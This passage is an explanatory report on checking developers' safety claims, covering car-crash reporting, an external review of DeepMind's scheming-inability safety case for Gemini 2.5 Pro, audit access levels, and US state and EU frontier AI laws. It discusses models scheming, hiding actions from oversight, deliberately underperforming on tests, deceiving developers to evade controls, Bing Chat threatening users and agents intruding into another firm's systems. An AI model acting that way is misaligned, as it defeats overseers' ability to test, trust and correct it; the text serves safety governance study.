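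The federal database includes Tesla's Level 2 crashes only when they are serious, and it does not include miles driven. Tesla publishes its own figures for miles driven per crash, but outsiders cannot reproduce them without the underlying records. Tesla has counted a crash if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. If the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, the crash would therefore appear in the federal data but not in Tesla's. Because a human supervises the system, any crash rate measures the driver and the software together.

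Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, which put it under the same fuller reporting duties for automated driving systems as Waymo. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In its 2025 reports on the Austin service, Tesla withheld the written accounts from the public, while Waymo's were public. Without these accounts, a researcher can learn that a Tesla hit a fixed object at low speed but not why.

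The rules allowed Tesla to do this, and NHTSA itself receives the full text. Nobody else does, including state governments, because NHTSA says federal law prevents it from sharing confidential material with them. Raw crash counts can also be unfair to Tesla. Its cars send data back to the company, so it can learn of, and must then report, crashes that a manufacturer without such a connection would never hear about.

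The official records therefore support only the conclusion that outsiders can test Waymo's main safety claim against other records but cannot test Tesla's in the same way. They do not show which company's systems are safer.

### Checking a company's reports against other records

Operator data are usable when companies share a definition of what they count, the number of miles is known, and someone other than the operator has recorded the outcome. Companies can count airbag deployments more consistently than takeovers, because an airbag deployment does not depend on a driver's caution. Under California's new rules, the DMV will receive both mileage and copies of federal crash reports from companies that apply to deploy, so it can calculate crash rates, which NHTSA's public data do not allow. It would still need to separate the miles by road type before comparing two companies.

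A state could test the third condition with records it already has. It would look in the federal database for each serious crash that police had recorded involving a company's driverless cars. If police had recorded 60 such crashes and all 60 appeared, the state could be 95% confident that the company was leaving out no more than about 5% of crashes of that kind. If ten were missing, the state would have reason to doubt the company's published rates and to ask NHTSA to investigate.

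This method requires no access to the company's software and no cooperation from the company, but it does require an outside record. Such records are harder to find for the incidents that some laws now require developers of general-purpose models to report. For self-driving cars, the method covers only crashes that police attend. The company's own log may be the only record of hard braking, minor scrapes and takeovers, so a regulator that wants to rely on data about these events has to inspect the log.

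## Outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Outsiders have to judge a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability mainly from the developer's own argument and tests, because there are no independent records like those left by a serious car crash. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published a safety case making such a claim about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, presents a review of that safety case from outside the company.

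### The claim and its support

A model is "scheming" if it secretly pursues aims its developer does not want. DeepMind argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had such aims, it would lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. Researchers call this an inability argument. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model has no such aims, which would be harder.

DeepMind first claimed that, to scheme, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can (stealth) and to understand and use facts about its own situation (situational awareness). It then ran proxy tests, which are tasks that stand in for real scheming. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and fell short of the pass mark for situational awareness. DeepMind inferred from these results that the model could not cause severe harm when the company deployed it internally.

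Because the model would need both abilities, the argument still holds if the tests are wrong about one of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has each ability despite its test results. If the two errors are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would appear to lack both abilities, so the errors would occur together and the chance that it has both could be close to 10%. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out.

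### What the reviewers had to work with

Six people carried out the review, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review records no reply from the company. Apart from that clarification, the team relied on public documents, including the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

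These documents left basic questions open, and the reviewers had to supply their own answers or proceed without them:

- **Purpose.** They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they listed 14 purposes it might have had.
- **Severe harm.** DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
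- **The system.** It was unclear whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The team drew up its own description of a deployed system, with eleven components. By their account, the tests mainly examined one of them, the language model itself.
- **The setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

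Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter a developer's tendency to favour its own case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped devise for building and checking safety arguments. Some of their criticisms concern departures from the method's prescribed format, which matter less to a decision than gaps in the evidence.

### The weaknesses they found

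The reviewers' most important objections are to DeepMind's starting claim about what scheming requires. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human staff. They also found that the research DeepMind cited on situational awareness shows that the ability matters for safety, but not how much of it a model would need.

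The reviewers cite two accidents under ordinary oversight as counter-examples to the claim that only exceptional stealth could lead to severe harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both accidents were mistakes, while DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate and hidden action. The accidents weaken the claim by showing that one bad change can get past normal controls and do great damage, but they don't show that a scheming model could bring about such a change.

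The tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. They consider two of the five stealth tests informative. They describe two of the others inconsistently, as weak evidence in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

The reviewers weighed the results by asking how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave no numbers because any numbers would be highly subjective, so the ones here are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose a model without an ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that can use the ability on those particular tasks fails 10% of the time. Failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 9.5. But if the tests resemble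 real use so little that a model with the ability in real use would still fail half the time, failure multiplies the odds that it lacks the ability in real use by only 1.9. The reviewers similarly found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities as tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

The reviewers also argue that testing a model's behaviour from the outside can never be enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Engineers of such systems typically have to show a failure probability of about one in a billion, which would take about three billion trials without a failure, by the arithmetic in the first section. No current AI safety case could meet this standard by testing alone, so the objection applies to the whole field. The reviewers say the same of the shortcomings they found.

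DeepMind has a reasonable defence. It had itself published ten of the review's 20 objections to the logic of the argument, and it released its tests for others to use. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not establish that DeepMind had used it for one. If the safety case was exploratory research, an incomplete argument with a list of its weaknesses is a useful contribution. The reviewers would have had much less to criticise if DeepMind had published only a favourable summary, and they acknowledge that reviews like theirs could discourage companies from publishing.

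### How one objection changes the decision

Suppose a manager at DeepMind must decide whether staff may use the model with access to company documents and memory that carries over between tasks. The safety case seems to support allowing it, since the model did badly on the awareness tests.

The reviewers object that a model may not need to work out where it is running and what it is for if its instructions, documents or stored notes contain that information. Poor results from a model tested mostly without such material are therefore weak evidence about the system the manager is considering.

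If the setting gives the system this awareness, the argument depends on the stealth tests alone. In the earlier example, the chance that the system has everything DeepMind says scheming requires then rises from 1% to 10%. To cause a disaster, the system would also need harmful aims and an opportunity to act on them, but a manager who would accept a 1% chance of the system meeting DeepMind's requirements might not accept a 10% chance.

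The objection means that the manager has evidence about a different system. It does not show that the complete system is dangerous, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim that it does. They suggest that the developer either test the complete system or limit the claim to what it tested. The manager could therefore approve the model without the documents and memory for now, or wait for new tests. If the company had already allowed the wider use, it would need other grounds for that decision, such as the strength of its monitoring, and evidence for them.

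### What a developer should supply

The reviewers set out what a developer should give to anyone who has to judge a safety case. The table compares their main requests with what they found in DeepMind's published material.

| Subject | What the developer should supply | What DeepMind published |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | What the case is meant to support, and whether it is a justification or research | No clear statement |
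| The system and setting | The model version, tools, memory and safeguards, who will use them for what, and who can intervene | The models tested, and the words "internal deployment" |
| The evidence | The test design and settings, the reasons for each pass mark, and why the results should hold in deployment | Detailed tests, but little argument that the results carry over |
| What would overturn it | Findings that would defeat the conclusion, and changes that would end its validity | Known weaknesses, and an informal limit of four months for immediate successors |

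The last row matters because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumes are missing. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers. The review appeared in April 2026, almost a year after the safety case and long after the four months had ended, so it came too late to inform decisions about the models the case covered.

The reviewers also ask for documents that are standard in older safety-critical industries, such as a log of possible hazards and a numerical target for acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative target: a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody can yet measure the risk from a frontier model that precisely, but a stated target lets a reviewer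 see how far the evidence falls short.

### The regulator's difficulty

In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator must approve the operator's safety case before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, which also knows the most about the system.

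This arrangement spares the regulator from working out for itself which safety measures are adequate, and lets the developer choose methods that suit the system and change them as the technology changes.

But the regulator then has to judge an argument written by the better-informed party. It may not notice what the developer has left out, and it may come to rely on the industry for its idea of good practice. The judgement is also more subjective than checking whether a company has followed a rule. Buhl and colleagues warn that, without a capable reviewer, errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort safety cases. They want reviewing bodies to have expertise in both AI and risk, access to models and the power to demand information. They note that governments may need to pay unusually high salaries to attract the staff.

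The DeepMind review shows what the power to demand information would change. The team spotted many of the gaps on first reading, and then spent much of its time constructing the descriptions and risk analyses that it lacked. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A regulator that grants licences can do exactly that, because an undefined term is a reason to withhold approval. Outside reviewers can only publish their complaint. (The next section covers what current laws require.)

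Buhl and colleagues also suggest that a regulator could commission a third party to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. The DeepMind review is close to a risk case, although nobody with authority over the company had asked for it. A risk case would give the regulator a second argument to compare with the developer's, but if both relied on the same published documents, both would lack whatever information those documents left out.

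Inability arguments will also become harder to make as models improve. A developer whose model has a dangerous ability must argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model is trustworthy, and Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either argument. The regulator would then need to know even more about what happens inside the company.

### What each level of access allows a reviewer to conclude

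*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify. Higher levels require more time and more access to confidential information. The last column of the table applies each level to a case like DeepMind's.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
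| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model and some non-public information | Whether the auditor's own tests give similar results |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company tested as it described, whether the model held back, and how oversight works in practice |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to the models and authority to examine any concern | Whether other models or uses carry risks that the safety case omits |
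| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on systems, hardware and management | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving the auditor |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor may find honest mistakes but is less likely to detect fraud.

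On this scale, the DeepMind review falls below AAL-1. The team reports that it had no special access to the model and saw no confidential documents, and that it received only a clarification of the main claim. Three months of part-time work would have been enough for an AAL-1 audit, but more time with public documents could not have revealed what DeepMind left out of them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits.

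The review can therefore support conclusions about the published argument, such as whether its terms are clear and its steps follow, but not about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe or whether DeepMind has better unpublished evidence. The team could have gone a little further without DeepMind's help by running the released tests on the public model, but it reports no such runs.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Their lowest level lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information. The middle level adds substantial information and a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. The highest gives full access,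 including the ability to train the model further. They match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not define "appropriate" in practical detail.

Limited access can lead evaluators to miss dangerous abilities. A public version of a model may refuse a task it could perform, and query limits may leave too few results for a reliable conclusion. Access to a version without safeguards, or to the model's written reasoning, helps evaluators distinguish refusal from inability. More time also helps, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

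An inability argument fails if an outside evaluator with little access finds the dangerous ability. But if the same evaluator finds nothing, the developer's case is hardly stronger, because the evaluator may have missed the ability. A regulator that sees "external testers found no concerns" in a system card therefore needs to know what access those testers had.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have several reasons to restrict what outsiders can see. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters learns how to get past its safeguards, and a leak could help attackers. Access can also expose trade secrets. Even partial access can reveal a model's size and design, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Outside testing also takes up employees' time and can delay a release.

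Charnock and colleagues believe developers can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries. An evaluator can run tests through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the model, or read sensitive documents on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. A single liaison and standard terms would save staff time. But some of the technical tools are not ready for wide use, and experience from other industries does not show that these safeguards would protect a frontier model from a determined spy.

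The reasons for secrecy apply to only some of the information the outside reviewers lacked. Details of DeepMind's monitoring could help an attacker, so the company might reasonably show them only to a few trusted people. That concern doesn't apply to a definition of severe harm or a statement of whether the case supported a deployment decision. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers must withhold some evidence, but ask them to say that it exists and explain its role in the argument.

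One round of this review took about four person-months, which would be hard to fit into the short gap before a typical release. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers start writing the safety case while they are still designing and training the model. Nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts. A reviewer of an AI system could do the same and settle the definitions and scope early, so that only the test results would have to wait for the finished model.

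## Laws that rely on evidence written by AI developers

Recent laws on frontier models require developers to write down how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to publish the document or send it to the government. These laws give officials less control than a nuclear regulator has over a power plant, because no developer needs an official's approval to release a model.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The United States has no comparable federal law, only a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

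### What developers must write

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must produce four kinds of document:

- a framework, published on the company's website, that describes how it approaches ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third-party assessors and the risks of using its own models internally
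- a transparency report, published no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model, that summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement (a system card can serve as this report)
- a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
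- a report to Cal OES on any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, with a 24-hour deadline for alerting a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

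California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same definition. A developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore not have to report the theft in any of the three states unless someone was hurt or the damage was catastrophic.

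An incident report under SB 53 can also be very short. The law specifies four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. It does not require logs or test results. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for submissions.

The table compares the four regimes. The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

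| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries | The same, plus a registration statement | The same as California, plus an annual audit report | Safety framework, plus a report on each model put on the market |
| Who receives them | The public, and Cal OES for confidential material | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
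| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Means of checking | No inspection or testing power | Registration, but no independent check | Outside audit from 2028 | Power to demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

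The audit is the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly updates to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) incorrectly says that Illinois also goes beyond California in these requirements.

### From OpenAI's framework to the attorney general

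OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 gives an idea of what an official can do with these documents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group rather than a state body, alleged that the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

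The watchdog could compare OpenAI's promise with its practice because SB 53 requires developers to publish an account of both, but the law does not require any official to make that comparison. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and Cal OES receives only the internal-use summaries and incident reports.

A lawyer in the California attorney general's office who took up the complaint would first have to establish what the framework required. OpenAI wrote the framework, and if it can be read as requiring no extra safeguards for this model, the company can argue that it complied. The lawyer would then have to find out which safeguards were running on the day of release. The transparency report only has to summarise the steps taken, so the answer is probably in OpenAI's internal records.

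SB 53 contains no power to demand those records, but the attorney general has general investigative powers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI in a separate inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The state knew of those incidents largely because companies had disclosed them.

With proof of a violation, the attorney general can sue under SB 53 for up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold. He can use a company's documents to punish it for breaking its own promises, but not to approve, block, restrict or withdraw a model. The law also sets no level of risk above which a model is too dangerous to deploy.

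Penalising broken promises gives developers a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing before every release breaks the law if it stops a day early, but one that promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" can hardly break it. The state cannot correct this by specifying what a framework must contain, because legislators cut the attorney general's rulemaking power from the final bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

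These incentives support the objection that companies will write their reports to satisfy lawyers. Publishing the frameworks limits the problem somewhat, since competitors, journalists and customers can see when one has little substance. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

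California chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom wanted regulation with a firmer empirical basis and then set up an expert group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'"

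*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the reasoning. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

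Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing, and several contributors now work for organisations with a direct interest in the law. Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, which receives the confidential reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the group behind the California report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. According to the report, all three did their work on it before changing jobs. The contributors' experience is valuable, but some are assessing an approach they helped create.

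The Carnegie report says that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, finds no independent means of verification in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The text of SB 53 supports Kwon and Casper. It lets California punish false statements, and it protects employees who report dangers, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. These provisions help the state act on a false claim once someone has exposed it, but they don't let officials test a model to find out whether a claim is true.

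According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

The first choice is difficult because computing power and revenue are imperfect signs of danger. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could tell if the law applies to a company. As training becomes more efficient, a lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but it would also burden companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

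More detailed frameworks would make broken promises easier to spot, but they could also help attackers. Under the current penalties, the companies that disclose the most would also be the most exposed to lawsuits.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but doesn't specify what it should do next. From 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. If only two or three companies have reported incidents, the office will find it hard to write an informative summary without revealing who they are.

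### What the EU's AI Office receives

European officials get more information and have more power to check it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that provide such models can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write a general safety framework and a separate report on each model. The model report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risk acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards. Companies must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to send the full report. Companies may redact the report only where national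 security law requires them to. The report gives the AI Office much of the detail that DeepMind's outside reviewers lacked.

The code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. A company that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The company first judges for itself whether either exception applies, so the AI Office has to read the reasons it gives.

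If those reasons are weak, the Commission can demand the documents behind them. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and this may include access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for giving incorrect or misleading answers. These powers let the Commission treat a model report as the start of an inquiry in a way that SB 53 does not allow in California.

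Companies still make some of the most important judgements. Kwon and Casper note that the code lets companies define their own risk levels and the criteria for accepting a risk. Companies must update a model report when the model's capabilities change materially, but they decide what is material. A model could gain new tools and further training in many small steps, none of which seems large enough to require an update.

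### What downstream companies and deployers learn

Unlike regulators, most organisations that use AI never see a model report. The AI Act has separate rules for what they must be told.

A company that provides a general-purpose model must give documentation to any business that wants to build the model into its own product, which should enable the business to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, maximum input size, licence and some information about the training data, but not test results. A firm building a medical chatbot on someone else's model may therefore learn how to connect to the model, while the detailed evidence about its risks goes to the AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and legislators have not postponed them.

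Deployers of high-risk systems will receive more useful information. Vendors will have to supply instructions that state the accuracy measured in testing, the circumstances that may reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. But the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

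SB 53 does not separately require developers to inform deployers. Deployers can read the public transparency report, which must list a model's intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions.

### Finding out whom the law covers

All of these rules depend on the regulator knowing which companies and models they apply to. Kwon and Casper explain why a regulator may not know this for systems that a company uses only in-house. A regulator normally establishes jurisdiction first, then demands information, and then decides whether the company has complied. To establish jurisdiction over an internal system, the regulator needs to know how much computing power was used to train it and how the company uses it. But the regulator can compel the company to reveal those facts only if it already has jurisdiction.

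Regulators can learn about a product on the market in other ways, such as from user complaints and researchers' tests, but they may have no such sources for an internal system. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could ask developers for code, training data and model weights. A company that never released its model could ignore this duty for years because officials would not know whom to ask.

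The problem is smaller for well-known companies, because officials don't need special powers to work out that SB 53 covers OpenAI and Google. They are more likely to overlook an obscure developer, or an unannounced system at a well-known one.

A research company funded by investors could train a model above California's threshold and use it only to design better models. With no revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer, so it would not have to write a framework or send the state internal-use summaries. It would not have to publish a transparency report either, because it had not made the model available to anyone else. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

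New York requires large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. This tells officials which companies to ask, but not what systems those companies have. The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold. Both schemes rely on companies to report themselves. A regulator could check for companies that hadn't done so if suppliers of computing power reported very large training runs, much as police records can reveal crashes that a car company didn't report.

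SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover internal use once officials know about a company. But both refer to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, and neither defines the word. The summaries can also miss rapid changes. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. Its abilities may be different by March, but if the company treats each change as minor, the state won't learn of them until the next summary.

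In Europe, a company must submit the detailed model report only when it puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that much internal use should still come under the AI Act, because building a model into a system for the company's own use may count as putting the model on the market. Nobody has tested that interpretation. Until someone does, the AI Office may receive only the company's general framework and reports of serious incidents.

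OpenAI has itself called for stronger rules on models still under development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security.

### Whether unverified reports are worth having

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues for starting with rules that require companies to document and disclose risks. It reasons that if companies hold most of the evidence of harm, legislators who refuse to regulate until they have strong evidence help to keep that evidence out of reach. The paper compares this with debates over tobacco and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation.

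One example is Bing Chat, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023. Users found that it sometimes deceived or threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes.

The Bing Chat example is a better argument for disclosure in general than for SB 53. Nobody was injured, so the chatbot's behaviour would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident, even if the model had been large enough for the law to apply. A similar case arose in 2026. Mission Local reports that a Cal OES official told legislators that an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another company's systems "did not meet the threshold" for a report (see the next section). At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee,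 said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

The internal-use summaries could be more valuable because they do not depend on anyone having been hurt. But SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" and sets no minimum standard for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule rewards a company for assessing its risks less thoroughly. A company cannot simply stop assessing internal risks, because its framework must describe how it does so and it must follow that framework, but it can promise very little in the framework.

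Even a thorough summary might not reach the people who write the next law. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that companies may redact what they consider trade secrets. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. It gives no such permission for internal-use summaries, and it requires Cal OES to limit access to them to staff who need to see them. There are good security reasons for this, but if the purpose is to inform later policy, it is a drawback that the most informative documents are available to the fewest people.

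Staffing is another constraint, because deciding whether a summary is misleading requires someone who understands the tests and can question the people who ran them. A small team could easily read the summaries themselves, since Cal OES would receive 40 a year if ten companies each sent one every three months. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources or expertise to deal with national security threats, and want more information shared with the federal government. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to decide what reports must contain.

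Unverified reports are more useful for some decisions than for others. A legislator deciding whether to require outside testing can learn from the fact that most transparency reports mention none, even if each company described its own tests in flattering terms. An official deciding whether a particular model is safe needs to know whether the developer's claims about it are accurate, which the developer's own summary cannot establish. Published statements can also become more useful later, because if an employee or a subpoena reveals what happened, the attorney general can compare it with what the company told the public.

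### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois will be the first state to have someone other than the developer check compliance. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send them to the state.

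An audit could answer the Midas Project's question about OpenAI, because an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether the promised safeguards were running. It would be less helpful in judging whether the promises were good enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements. If a framework calls for one easy test of hacking ability, and the company ran that test and recorded the result, the auditor may have nothing to object to.

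The audits are also infrequent. A company that releases a new model every two months will release six between annual audits, so the auditor will often be describing safeguards on models that the company has already replaced. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which will usually want to be hired again. As with the AI Assurance Levels in the previous section, how much confidence an audit deserves will depend largely on the access the auditor gets.

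A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Instead of audits, the final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

In 2026 California adopted two laws that could help the AI auditing profession develop. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, says that SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and that the state's Government Operations Agency will direct the system.

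A summer 2026 version of SB 813, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created two kinds of standard. An assessment against the minimum standard would have checked whether a system complied with state law. An assessment against the advanced standard would have judged whether the system's risks were acceptable given its purpose, the people it affected and the harm it could do, a judgment that an Illinois audit may leave out. But a voluntary scheme will mainly attract developers who expect to do well, and if a developer has no assessment, outsiders will not know whether it feared the result or wanted to save money.

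The committee's analysis also describes a proposal from Anthropic that would make outside assessment mandatory and expand the assessors' role. Assessors would have access to a developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether the redactions were justified and whether they agreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. Anthropic would be subject to such a rule, though it can afford compliance more easily than a smaller competitor could. The proposal would give officials a second opinion on the risk, which neither SB 53 nor a compliance audit provides.

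## Security incidents in 2026 and who held the records

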